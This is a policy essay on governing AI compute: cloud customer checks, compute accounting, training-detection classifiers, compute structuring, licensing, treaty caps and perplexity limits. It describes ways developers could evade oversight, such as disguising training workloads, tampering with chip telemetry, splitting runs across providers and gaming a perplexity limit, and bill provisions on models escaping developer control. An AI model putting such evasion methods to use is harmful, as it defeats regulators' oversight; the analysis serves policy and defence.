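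### Finding out who the customer is

Egan and Heim proposed identity checks only for customers whose total computing exceeded about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The provider would collect the customer's company registration documents, tax number and list of directors. It would also record the name, birth date, nationality and home address of each *beneficial owner*, a person who ultimately controls the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would check these details against government registers and lists of restricted companies, and ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

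Some answers would trigger a report to the government. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include money from an unclear source, a request for far more compute than the best current models need, large flows of data to a country of concern, and directors who currently hold posts at research institutions in such a country. These signs are broader than the export rule's test, which is based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. They would also flag many innocent firms, such as a company that exchanges a lot of data with China because it has many users there.

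Shell companies are the obvious way to evade customer checks. If five partners each hold 20 per cent of a company, none of them reaches the ownership threshold, and the provider has to work out who is really in control. Egan and Heim hoped that a new Treasury rule would help by requiring companies registered in the United States to report their owners from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers adopt enhanced due diligence from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's owners. This would be excessive for a customer renting one server but is reasonable before signing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

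Resellers create a different problem, because the upstream provider sees only one customer, however many companies use the machines. If Megaspeed did sell remote access to Chinese companies, as officials quoted by McQue suspect, identity checks on Megaspeed alone would not have identified those companies. A reseller has to check its own customers and pass on what it learns, and someone has to check the reseller.

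### Counting operations from a bill

Once a provider knows who a customer is, it can estimate how much computing the customer has used. Heim and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. The simplest version is the calculation used earlier for a cluster at the export limit, with the chips and hours taken from billing records:

total operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

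Suppose a foreign AI company has rented H100s at two of an American provider's sites. Each chip can perform up to 3.56 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per hour, and the provider assumes the customer's software achieves 40 per cent of that, as in the earlier example.

| Rental | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Operations at full speed | Operations at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 20,000 | 2,400 | 48.0 million | 1.71 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
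| Site B | 4,000 | 720 | 2.9 million | 0.10 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | | 50.9 million | 1.81 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations. This customer would exceed the threshold at the chips' full 16-bit speed, but not at 40 per cent of it. Crossing it would take more than 55 per cent utilisation, which large training runs seldom achieve with 16-bit numbers. But some developers now train largely with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast. At 40 per cent of that speed, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the invoice doesn't show which kind of number the customer used.

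A cloud provider can use its billing records to rule out nearly all customers, because very few rent enough chips to reach the threshold even if they run them at full speed. For those few, the provider needs better information, either from the customer or from counters built into the chips that record how heavily the chips have been used.

The total also doesn't show how many jobs the customer ran. If the customer trained five separate models at site A, none of them came near 10²⁶ operations, and if it was running a chatbot at site B, the operations there were not training.

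Heim and colleagues want providers to watch the rate of use as well as the total. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips at site A would take about 146 days to reach 10²⁶. A customer could leave after 100 days and finish the model somewhere else, staying below the threshold at both providers, but a rental of 20,000 linked chips is already large enough to justify a question. (Heim and colleagues' own illustration has a developer needing about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent. Going by the chip's published speed, about 38,000 would do.)

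### Telling training from other work

A rule about training also requires the provider to know what the chips are doing, preferably without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data with one another at regular intervals, but send little to the internet. A chatbot's traffic, by contrast, rises and falls with its users' activity over the day. In interviews, six commercial providers said that companies like theirs often collected this kind of information already, to keep their machines running well.

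Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list which of its clusters could train a leading model and collect examples of jobs on them whose type is already known. It would use these to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts jobs into types. Each customer on such a cluster would declare what it was doing, and the provider would investigate if the classifier's result did not match. Checking finer details, such as which data went into a model, would require *confidential computing*, in which the chip certifies a fact about a job without revealing the rest. That technique was still unproven for this purpose.

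The best evidence available in 2024 came from a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this was good enough. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on clean, standard software, and a 5 per cent error rate is high when each error may lead a regulator to investigate an innocent customer.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) set a harder test by trying to fool their own classifier. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, covering AI training, ordinary use of AI models (*inference*) and unrelated work such as video processing. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already supply, including temperature, power and memory use. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly labelled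 3.06 per cent of the other runs as training.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise the disguised jobs. Against new types of disguise, the classifier averaged 95.2 per cent accuracy, or 92.2 per cent if the attacker could study earlier versions of it. On the hardest unfamiliar jobs, accuracy ranged from 87 per cent down to 43 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss.

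Even the headline figure needs careful interpretation. Suppose customers declare that 1,000 jobs are not training, and 20 of those declarations are false. If the customers who lied don't disguise their work, the classifier will catch nearly all of them, but it will also flag about 30 honest customers. A flag therefore justifies questioning a customer but is weak grounds for cutting off its service.

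The largest runs in the experiment used a single server with eight chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. Larger training runs may be easier for providers to detect, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of training spread over several chips, and a large cluster also produces network traffic that is hard to hide. Nobody has yet shown this with ten thousand chips and a customer determined to avoid detection.

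The method also depends on readings that nobody has tampered with. Ordinary cloud customers can't alter them, because the provider controls the underlying software. But some large customers rent "bare metal", meaning machines on which they install and run all the software themselves, and they could alter the readings, as could a company that owns its cluster. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a method that avoids this problem by measuring the electric current from outside the chip. The experiment recorded 930 five-second traces of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of unrelated work. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, partly because the traces show a distinctive pattern when a training program updates the model. After the classifier was trained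 further to recognise disguised workloads, it caught at least 99 per cent of hidden training under three of the four disguises tested. It did less well against the fourth, and evasion techniques will improve too. A test on one chip also gives little indication of what it would cost to fit sensors throughout a data centre.

Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate even in principle, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt a problem thousands of times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. While a model produces those attempts, the chips do much the same work as they would for paying users. Models also give better answers when they use more computing on each question, which involves no training. A regulator could count all operations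 regardless of purpose, but that would also cover every company that merely runs a popular service.

### Splitting the work between providers

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Customers who wanted to avoid the report learned to make several smaller deposits, a practice called *structuring* that is now a crime. A developer could do something similar by spreading a training run over several accounts or providers, one after another or at the same time.

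Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that a regulator could detect compute structuring. Their case rests more on assumptions than on experiments. They assume that fewer than ten providers would be able to train a frontier model, that all of them would check their customers' identity, and that they would report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The aim is to slow evaders down rather than make evasion impossible. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and they count a detection scheme as successful if it stretches this to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

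The assumption that only a few companies rent out large clusters already looks doubtful, now that several neoclouds and SpaceX do so alongside the hyperscalers. Seferis and Fist say that the exact number doesn't matter. That is fair if every provider reports, but even one large provider outside the system would leave a serious gap.

Heim and colleagues find some reassurance in how quickly computing needs grow. Each generation of leading models has needed roughly ten times the computing of the one before, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would have to split the work among more than ten providers to stay below it at each. This holds for the very largest projects, but a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations needs only three providers to stay under 10²⁶ at each, and the developer can use them one after another without any new technology.

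Training at several sites at once is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of about 500, but those experiments trained small models at only four sites with eight chips each. If the technique works at scale, shared reports will matter more than what any single provider can see.

Cloud providers that share details about their customers with rivals may be breaking competition law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Sending the reports to a public body would be safer than letting Amazon and Microsoft share customer information with each other.

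Sharing information does not help when a developer owns its cluster, because the developer would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would include such companies and send inspectors where necessary.

### The American rules so far

The United States has been trying to require customer checks by cloud providers since the last full day of the first Trump administration. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets, and did not concern AI. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The department asked for comments in September 2021.

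In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement for AI, ordering the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) invoked the same emergency powers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January. The law firm Blank Rome divides it into three parts. American providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written customer identification programme. The Commerce Department could restrict access for particular foreigners or a whole foreign jurisdiction. Providers and resellers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".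 Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal set no minimum size for the identification duty, so the duty would cover a foreign student renting one small server.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the proposal then stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025. Supporters were still asking for such a regime in 2026. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a supporter's article in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed it.

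In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which called for the reports on model training, but left in place his own 2021 order, which called for customer identification. BIS therefore has a good reason to drop the training reports if it ever completes the rule.

The proposed trigger is also hard to apply, because a provider must judge what a model might be capable of, usually before the model is finished and without looking at it. The i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on what customers certify about their own models. That would make the duty workable, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false certification.

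Supporters of the reports can reply that identification alone doesn't tell the government which foreign customer has just started a huge training run, and early warning was the main attraction of the scheme. Heim and colleagues would also check the customer's declaration against its bill and its pattern of computing, so a false declaration would carry some risk. On balance, it would probably be better to replace the test of a model's capabilities with a count of chips and hours for large customers. Providers know those figures for certain, and false positives from a classifier would not matter.

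### The Cloud Security Act

The *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House on 30 June 2026, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department if they suspect that customers linked to American adversaries are misusing their services, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. Current law generally forbids providers from volunteering a customer's content or records to the government, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies, so a company that reports a suspicious customer may be breaking the law.

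The bill's other sponsor, John Moolenaar, says in the same release that the bill will require cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. The release's own description of the bill mentions only permission to report, not a requirement to verify identities.

Permission to report would remove a real obstacle with almost no downside, but banking history suggests that few providers would use it. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Those banks were legally required to report, but this bill would only permit cloud companies to do so, and they might lose a customer with every report.

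### Cost, privacy and legal authority

Bank-style checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect the cost for cloud providers to be far lower, because a high threshold would leave only a handful of customers to check. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer in the worked example would owe about $100 million, and a thorough investigation of its owners would add very little. This argument doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal, which set no threshold.

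It was also unclear whether the 2024 proposal would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective. The objection is convincing for ordinary hacking. A criminal who needs one server for a week can use a stolen identity or rent from a foreign host, but a company that needs 20,000 linked AI chips for three months has far fewer providers to choose from and will find it harder to use a false identity. The case for customer checks is therefore stronger for large AI clusters than for hacking, the problem the checks were first meant to solve.

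On privacy, Heim and colleagues argue that the scheme mainly concerns a few large companies, and that laws such as Europe's data-protection regulation protect people more than firms. This argument holds for chip-hours and power readings but is weaker for the identity file, which contains the birth dates and home addresses of directors and owners. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everybody, so even a rule about foreigners would require it to collect information on Americans.

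Foreign customers also worry that the American government will see the records. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some of the information with the United States. This might satisfy allies such as France or Japan, but it would also slow the system and let each ally withhold information.

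The emergency-powers law that supports the 2021 order requires the president to keep declaring a national emergency, and it covers only dealings with foreigners. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to ask American developers about their training runs, but Heim and colleagues doubt that it could support continuous checks by providers. BIS can also use export law to reach foreign customers, and the Remote Access Security Act would expand that power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, warns that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. None of these laws clearly allows a regulator to make a provider check an American company that is training a model in the United States, so a scheme that treats domestic and foreign developers alike would need a new act of Congress.

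## Registering, licensing or capping large clusters

Customer checks work only when one company rents computing power from another. Meta trains models in its own data centres, so no cloud provider can check what it does, and export licences don't apply when Nvidia sells chips to an American company within the United States. A government could cover these cases by regulating the cluster itself, whoever owns it. The mildest rule would require owners to report large clusters. A stricter one would require a licence to build or operate them, and the strictest would ban clusters or training runs above a set size.

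### Reporting a cluster

President Biden's 2023 executive order is best known for asking developers about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The duty began at a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in one data centre joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, that comes to:

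10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

Almost no one owned a cluster this large in 2023. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports. American companies would tell BIS whether they had crossed either threshold or expected to within six months. BIS would send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the minimum network speed for a covered cluster to 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to cross either threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

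Officials can use a register of this kind to see whom to call after an accident and how fast the largest clusters are growing, but it gives them no power to refuse anything. Owners would find it hard to cheat, because a cluster of 100,000 AI chips draws 150 to 200 megawatts, so the electricity supplier knows about it, and Nvidia knows how many chips it sold.

The threshold had a technical fault because the order and the proposal counted raw operations, and a chip can perform more of these per second when the numbers are shorter. TPP largely corrects for this by multiplying operations by bit length. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 51,000 H100s working on 8-bit numbers, but only about 7,000 B300s working on 4-bit numbers. Training practices change, so even if few developers use 4-bit numbers now, BIS would have had to keep amending the figure to avoid registering many medium-sized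 neoclouds. A few unnecessary reports do little harm, but the same mistake in a licensing rule could delay dozens of companies that nobody meant to cover.

### A licence to build or operate

A regulator could require one permit before construction, when changing the site or the security plan is still cheap, and another before the cluster starts running. American nuclear plants have traditionally needed both. The operating permit could require the owner to keep logs of large jobs, admit inspectors and show that staff can stop a job quickly. If the owner broke these conditions, the regulator could suspend the permit, which takes far less time than a prosecution.

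Clusters are hard to license because their capacity and use can change after a permit is issued. An owner can multiply a cluster's capacity by changing the chips inside the same building, so the permit would have to state an amount of computing power, and the owner would have to apply again before a big upgrade. The same machines can also run a bank's chatbot one month and train a frontier model the next. The regulator couldn't learn of that change from a permit for the building, so a useful licence would have to include the customer checks and monitoring that researchers have proposed for cloud providers.

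The most prominent frontier AI proposals in Washington in late 2026 would not create such a licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The bill sets stricter duties for companies that spend more on AI development. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and the very largest must hire independent auditors, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). The bill's licences are for these auditors. A cloud company that owned 200,000 AI chips and only rented them out would not count as a frontier developer.

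The bill grew out of a wider 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists disclosure, third-party audits and whistleblower protection among the draft's frontier AI provisions. These, too, are duties of developers.

The draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is even further from a licensing scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess a developer and its models periodically, and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through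 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer and the public. With a licence, the applicant has to satisfy the regulator before running anything. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use while the government prepares its case, which might take too long if the danger is "imminent".

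Hashim also approves of parts of the draft, such as its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will rewrite part of it. Congress is moving slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, so a state that tried to license clusters on safety grounds could face a legal challenge.

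The best argument for licensing large clusters is that a regulator can refuse one before anyone has trained a dangerous model on it. But the best argument against it is that a licence would shield whoever got one first from rivals. Samuel Insull wanted state utility commissions because they would do the same for his company. The largest companies can afford the lawyers and the delay, while a neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips loses money every week they stand idle. Limiting how many companies may run large clusters would also make the government partly responsible for what those companies charge, so strict licensing would strengthen the case for price control.

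### Capping training or construction

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that nobody yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable models but let people keep using existing ones.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of a finished model. Any group of networked chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Because the cap applies to training and not to cluster size, owners could keep very large clusters as long as inspectors could confirm what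 the machines were doing.

Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. A company with an unregistered cluster just under the registration limit could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks, but its hardware would be obsolete before it could complete a banned run. The ban is very strict, since DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times what the ban allows.

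Inspectors would have many clusters to monitor, because sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars and many universities and medium-sized companies own more than sixteen. MIRI's researchers also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They are probably right that no milder measure would reliably halt AI progress at its present level, but that matters only to governments that want to halt it.

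A moratorium on construction would be simpler to enforce, because local officials can see a building site without access to anyone's computers, and state utility commissions already influence construction through their control of grid connections. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to new AI data centres, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a bill to impose one until Congress passed safeguards. Their concerns include jobs and electricity bills as well as safety.

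A halt to construction would leave existing clusters running, and their owners could keep replacing old chips with faster ones. Five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a halt would protect them from competitors that had not yet built. Construction can also move abroad. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity, and developers built across the strait in Johor. By the time Singapore began approving a few again in 2022, Malaysia had a large new industry, which now worries American export officials.

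### Why the thresholds are so far apart

Some thresholds are set by how many operations a cluster can perform each second, and others by the total number of operations in a training run. For the totals, the table gives the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold in 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold as written | H100 equivalents | What happens above it |
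|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and 2024 BIS proposal, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | Owner reports the cluster |
| Diffusion Rule (never enforced), most countries | 790 million TPP over three years | 50,000 | Imports stop, unless BIS has approved the operator |
| 2023 order and FRONTIER Act, models | 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 for 90 days | Developer reports (order) or becomes a "frontier developer" (Act) |
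| November 2026 export rule | 12 million TPP | 760 | Supplier or operator needs a licence to serve Chinese customers |
| MIRI draft treaty, training ban | 10²⁴ operations | 325 for 90 days | Nobody may train the model |
| MIRI draft treaty, clusters | 16 H100 equivalents | 16 | Chips move to a monitored facility |
| MIRI draft treaty, declared training | 10²² operations | 3 for 90 days | Developer declares the run and accepts monitoring |

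The highest cluster threshold is more than six thousand times the lowest. The Biden administration wanted early notice of the next generation of models without burdening anyone else, so it chose a figure that almost no existing cluster reached. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes far fewer chips, so its threshold is lower. MIRI's researchers believe the current frontier is already too close to danger and expect some developers to cheat, so they set their limits well below that frontier.

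Compute thresholds also have to account for better algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. Models below a fixed threshold would therefore become more capable every year, and a ban set at the present frontier would soon allow models it was meant to stop.

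### Is computing power still a good guide to danger?

Critics of all these rules argue that a count of operations was only ever a rough guide to what a model can do, and that it is becoming a worse one. The newest evidence for this concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each word fragment in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is

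L = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next)

where N is the number of fragments. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Both fall as the model's predictions improve.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss, a measure of prediction error, of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If better algorithms caused the change, developers are getting more from each computing operation, so a cap on operations restrains them less than it used to.

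But the cause is uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In spring 2026, on this account, it released a model that combined two years of accumulated research, and then used computing power it had not yet exploited. If so, part of the improvement came from larger training runs, which would have shown up in a count of operations. METR's chart plots loss against release dates rather than computing used, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right. The finding is good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that compute no longer matters.

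A second problem is that much recent progress has come after pretraining, from *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

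Models that reason at length before they answer became common at about the same time, and they use more computing per question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can neatly separate their effects. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that many governments wrote their laws assuming that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, and that the move to reasoning undermines this assumption.

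This is a serious objection to a threshold that counts only pretraining. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which also counts later modifications, and weaker still against a rule based on cluster size, which counts chips regardless of their use. But a cluster rule can miss computing spread across many sites. Copies of a finished model can answer questions, or attempt tasks for reinforcement learning, in a hundred small data centres about as well as in one big one. A company with 1,000 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites would have owed no cluster report under the 2023 order. Adding up all the chips a company owns or rents would fix this, but it would also cover many firms that only run other people's models.

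Distributed training widens the same gap. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite were small, but Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, using its own fast network to connect them. The definition President Biden signed covered only computers in a single building, so it was already out of date when he signed it. The November 2026 export rule is better on this point because it counts linked sites together.

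Caps face a further difficulty because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether that process could keep accelerating if computing stayed fixed. Davidson thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running short of chips for experiments, which rules out the more confident predictions of a bottleneck. A shortage could still appear later, especially if some of the best methods only work at larger scale. So a hardware freeze would probably slow progress, but a government should not count on it to stop it.

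All this makes compute a weaker measure of how dangerous a particular model is, but it still works well for finding the companies that might build a dangerous one. OpenAI and Anthropic each used more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and no developer has reached the frontier with a few thousand. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, uses its threshold in roughly this way. The number of computing operations determines which models it covers, but it defines catastrophic risk by conduct, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Restrepo says officials could also adjust the threshold by rule, whereas Hashim complains that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for a safe model.

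### Measuring the model instead

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, a regulator could try to limit capability directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure but has not named a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

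A limit on perplexity would solve the problem of algorithmic progress. A developer that found a way to train twice as efficiently would reach the limit with half the chips, whereas under a cap on operations it could build a better model. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that a company barred from improving its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 would have looked almost identical under a perplexity limit. A count of operations would at least have included the extra computing that o3 needed, though perhaps not in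 proportion to what it gained.

Developers could also manipulate the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every text fragment containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. It would therefore get the worst possible score, and its developer could release it freely. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but might struggle to assess a model whose developer had changed how it divides text into fragments or had trained it to predict something other than the next fragment.

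Larsen and colleagues also worry about an *overhang*, meaning progress that builds up unused behind a limit. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and a company that broke the rule, or a spy who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Limits on hardware have a similar problem if factories keep making chips that nobody may use. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit because the time gained may outweigh the harm from a later jump, but they would also restrict algorithmic research and have a third party judge compliance.

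That third party would need access inside the company. A chip maker, landlord or electricity supplier can count the machines before a training run starts, but none of them can see a model's loss. To learn it, a regulator would have to rely on the developer or put its own staff in the building. Anthropic says it will admit outside evaluators and proposes to publish measures that include how it divides its compute between activities, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation to include evaluators of this kind and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

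A government that inspects AI developers has to know which ones to visit, and it can find out cheaply from a register of clusters. Compute is a good enough basis for registration, because an owner who is registered unnecessarily only has to do some paperwork. It is a weak basis for refusing a licence unless the regulator also considers the owner's security and customers. The effect of a cap depends almost entirely on the chosen number, and any number will be wrong within a few years. Capability limits would still involve cloud providers indirectly. A provider that trains no models has no training loss to report, but its records of chips and hours would help inspectors find a developer that had left a training run off its list.

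## Does the market for AI computing need utility regulation?

Export controls, customer checks and cluster licences are security measures, and a government might want them even if hundreds of companies sold computing power cheaply. Utility regulation is justified on economic grounds, when customers depend on a service and competition does not protect them well enough. Economists have a strict test for this, and lawyers have several looser ones.

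### The natural-monopoly test

A *natural monopoly* exists when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If C(q) is the lowest possible cost of producing an amount q, then however two companies divide the output between them,

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

Water supply is the textbook case of a natural monopoly. Suppose it costs $90 million to lay pipes under a town and $10 million to treat and pump the water. One company can serve the town for $100 million. Two companies that each lay a full set of pipes and supply half the water will spend $190 million, which their customers will have to cover. It makes sense to let one company do the work and have a regulator limit its prices.

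A cloud provider also has one-off costs, such as writing its software. Suppose these are $10 billion, and each gigawatt of AI data centres then costs $40 billion, mostly for chips. One provider could build 20 gigawatts for $810 billion, while two could build ten each for a total of $820 billion. The inequality holds, so strictly speaking the market is a natural monopoly. But the second provider adds only 1.2 per cent to the cost, and a monopolist could easily overcharge by more than that.

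Actual cloud costs probably look more like the second example than the first. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that larger providers have lower average costs than smaller ones, and that most of what a newcomer spends on data centres and networks is a *sunk cost*, which it can't recover if it leaves the market. These findings are reasons to expect few providers, but they don't show that a single provider would be best.

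A single training run is hard to spread over separate clusters, so splitting a cluster between owners may be wasteful. That doesn't imply that one company should own every cluster.

*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Sitaraman and Narechania, claims to have found a natural monopoly in machine learning itself, but describes the cloud as an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Even the claim about machine learning looks doubtful while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models.

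### Grounds short of monopoly

Since the law doesn't require a monopoly, supporters of regulation can rely on other grounds, such as that a service is essential. Sitaraman and Narechania argue that AI resembles a utility partly because people want computing for what they can do with it, and many other businesses can't operate without it. Being essential can't be enough by itself. Food is essential too, but nobody regulates supermarkets as utilities, because shoppers can go to another grocer.

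A second ground for utility regulation is that a business controls a *bottleneck*, a point that its customers must pass through to reach their market. At the time of *Munn v. Illinois*, the grain-elevator case, nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen elevators and agreed on their prices every year. That concentration makes the case a useful precedent for regulating three hyperscalers, but no competition authority has found that the large cloud companies agree on prices.

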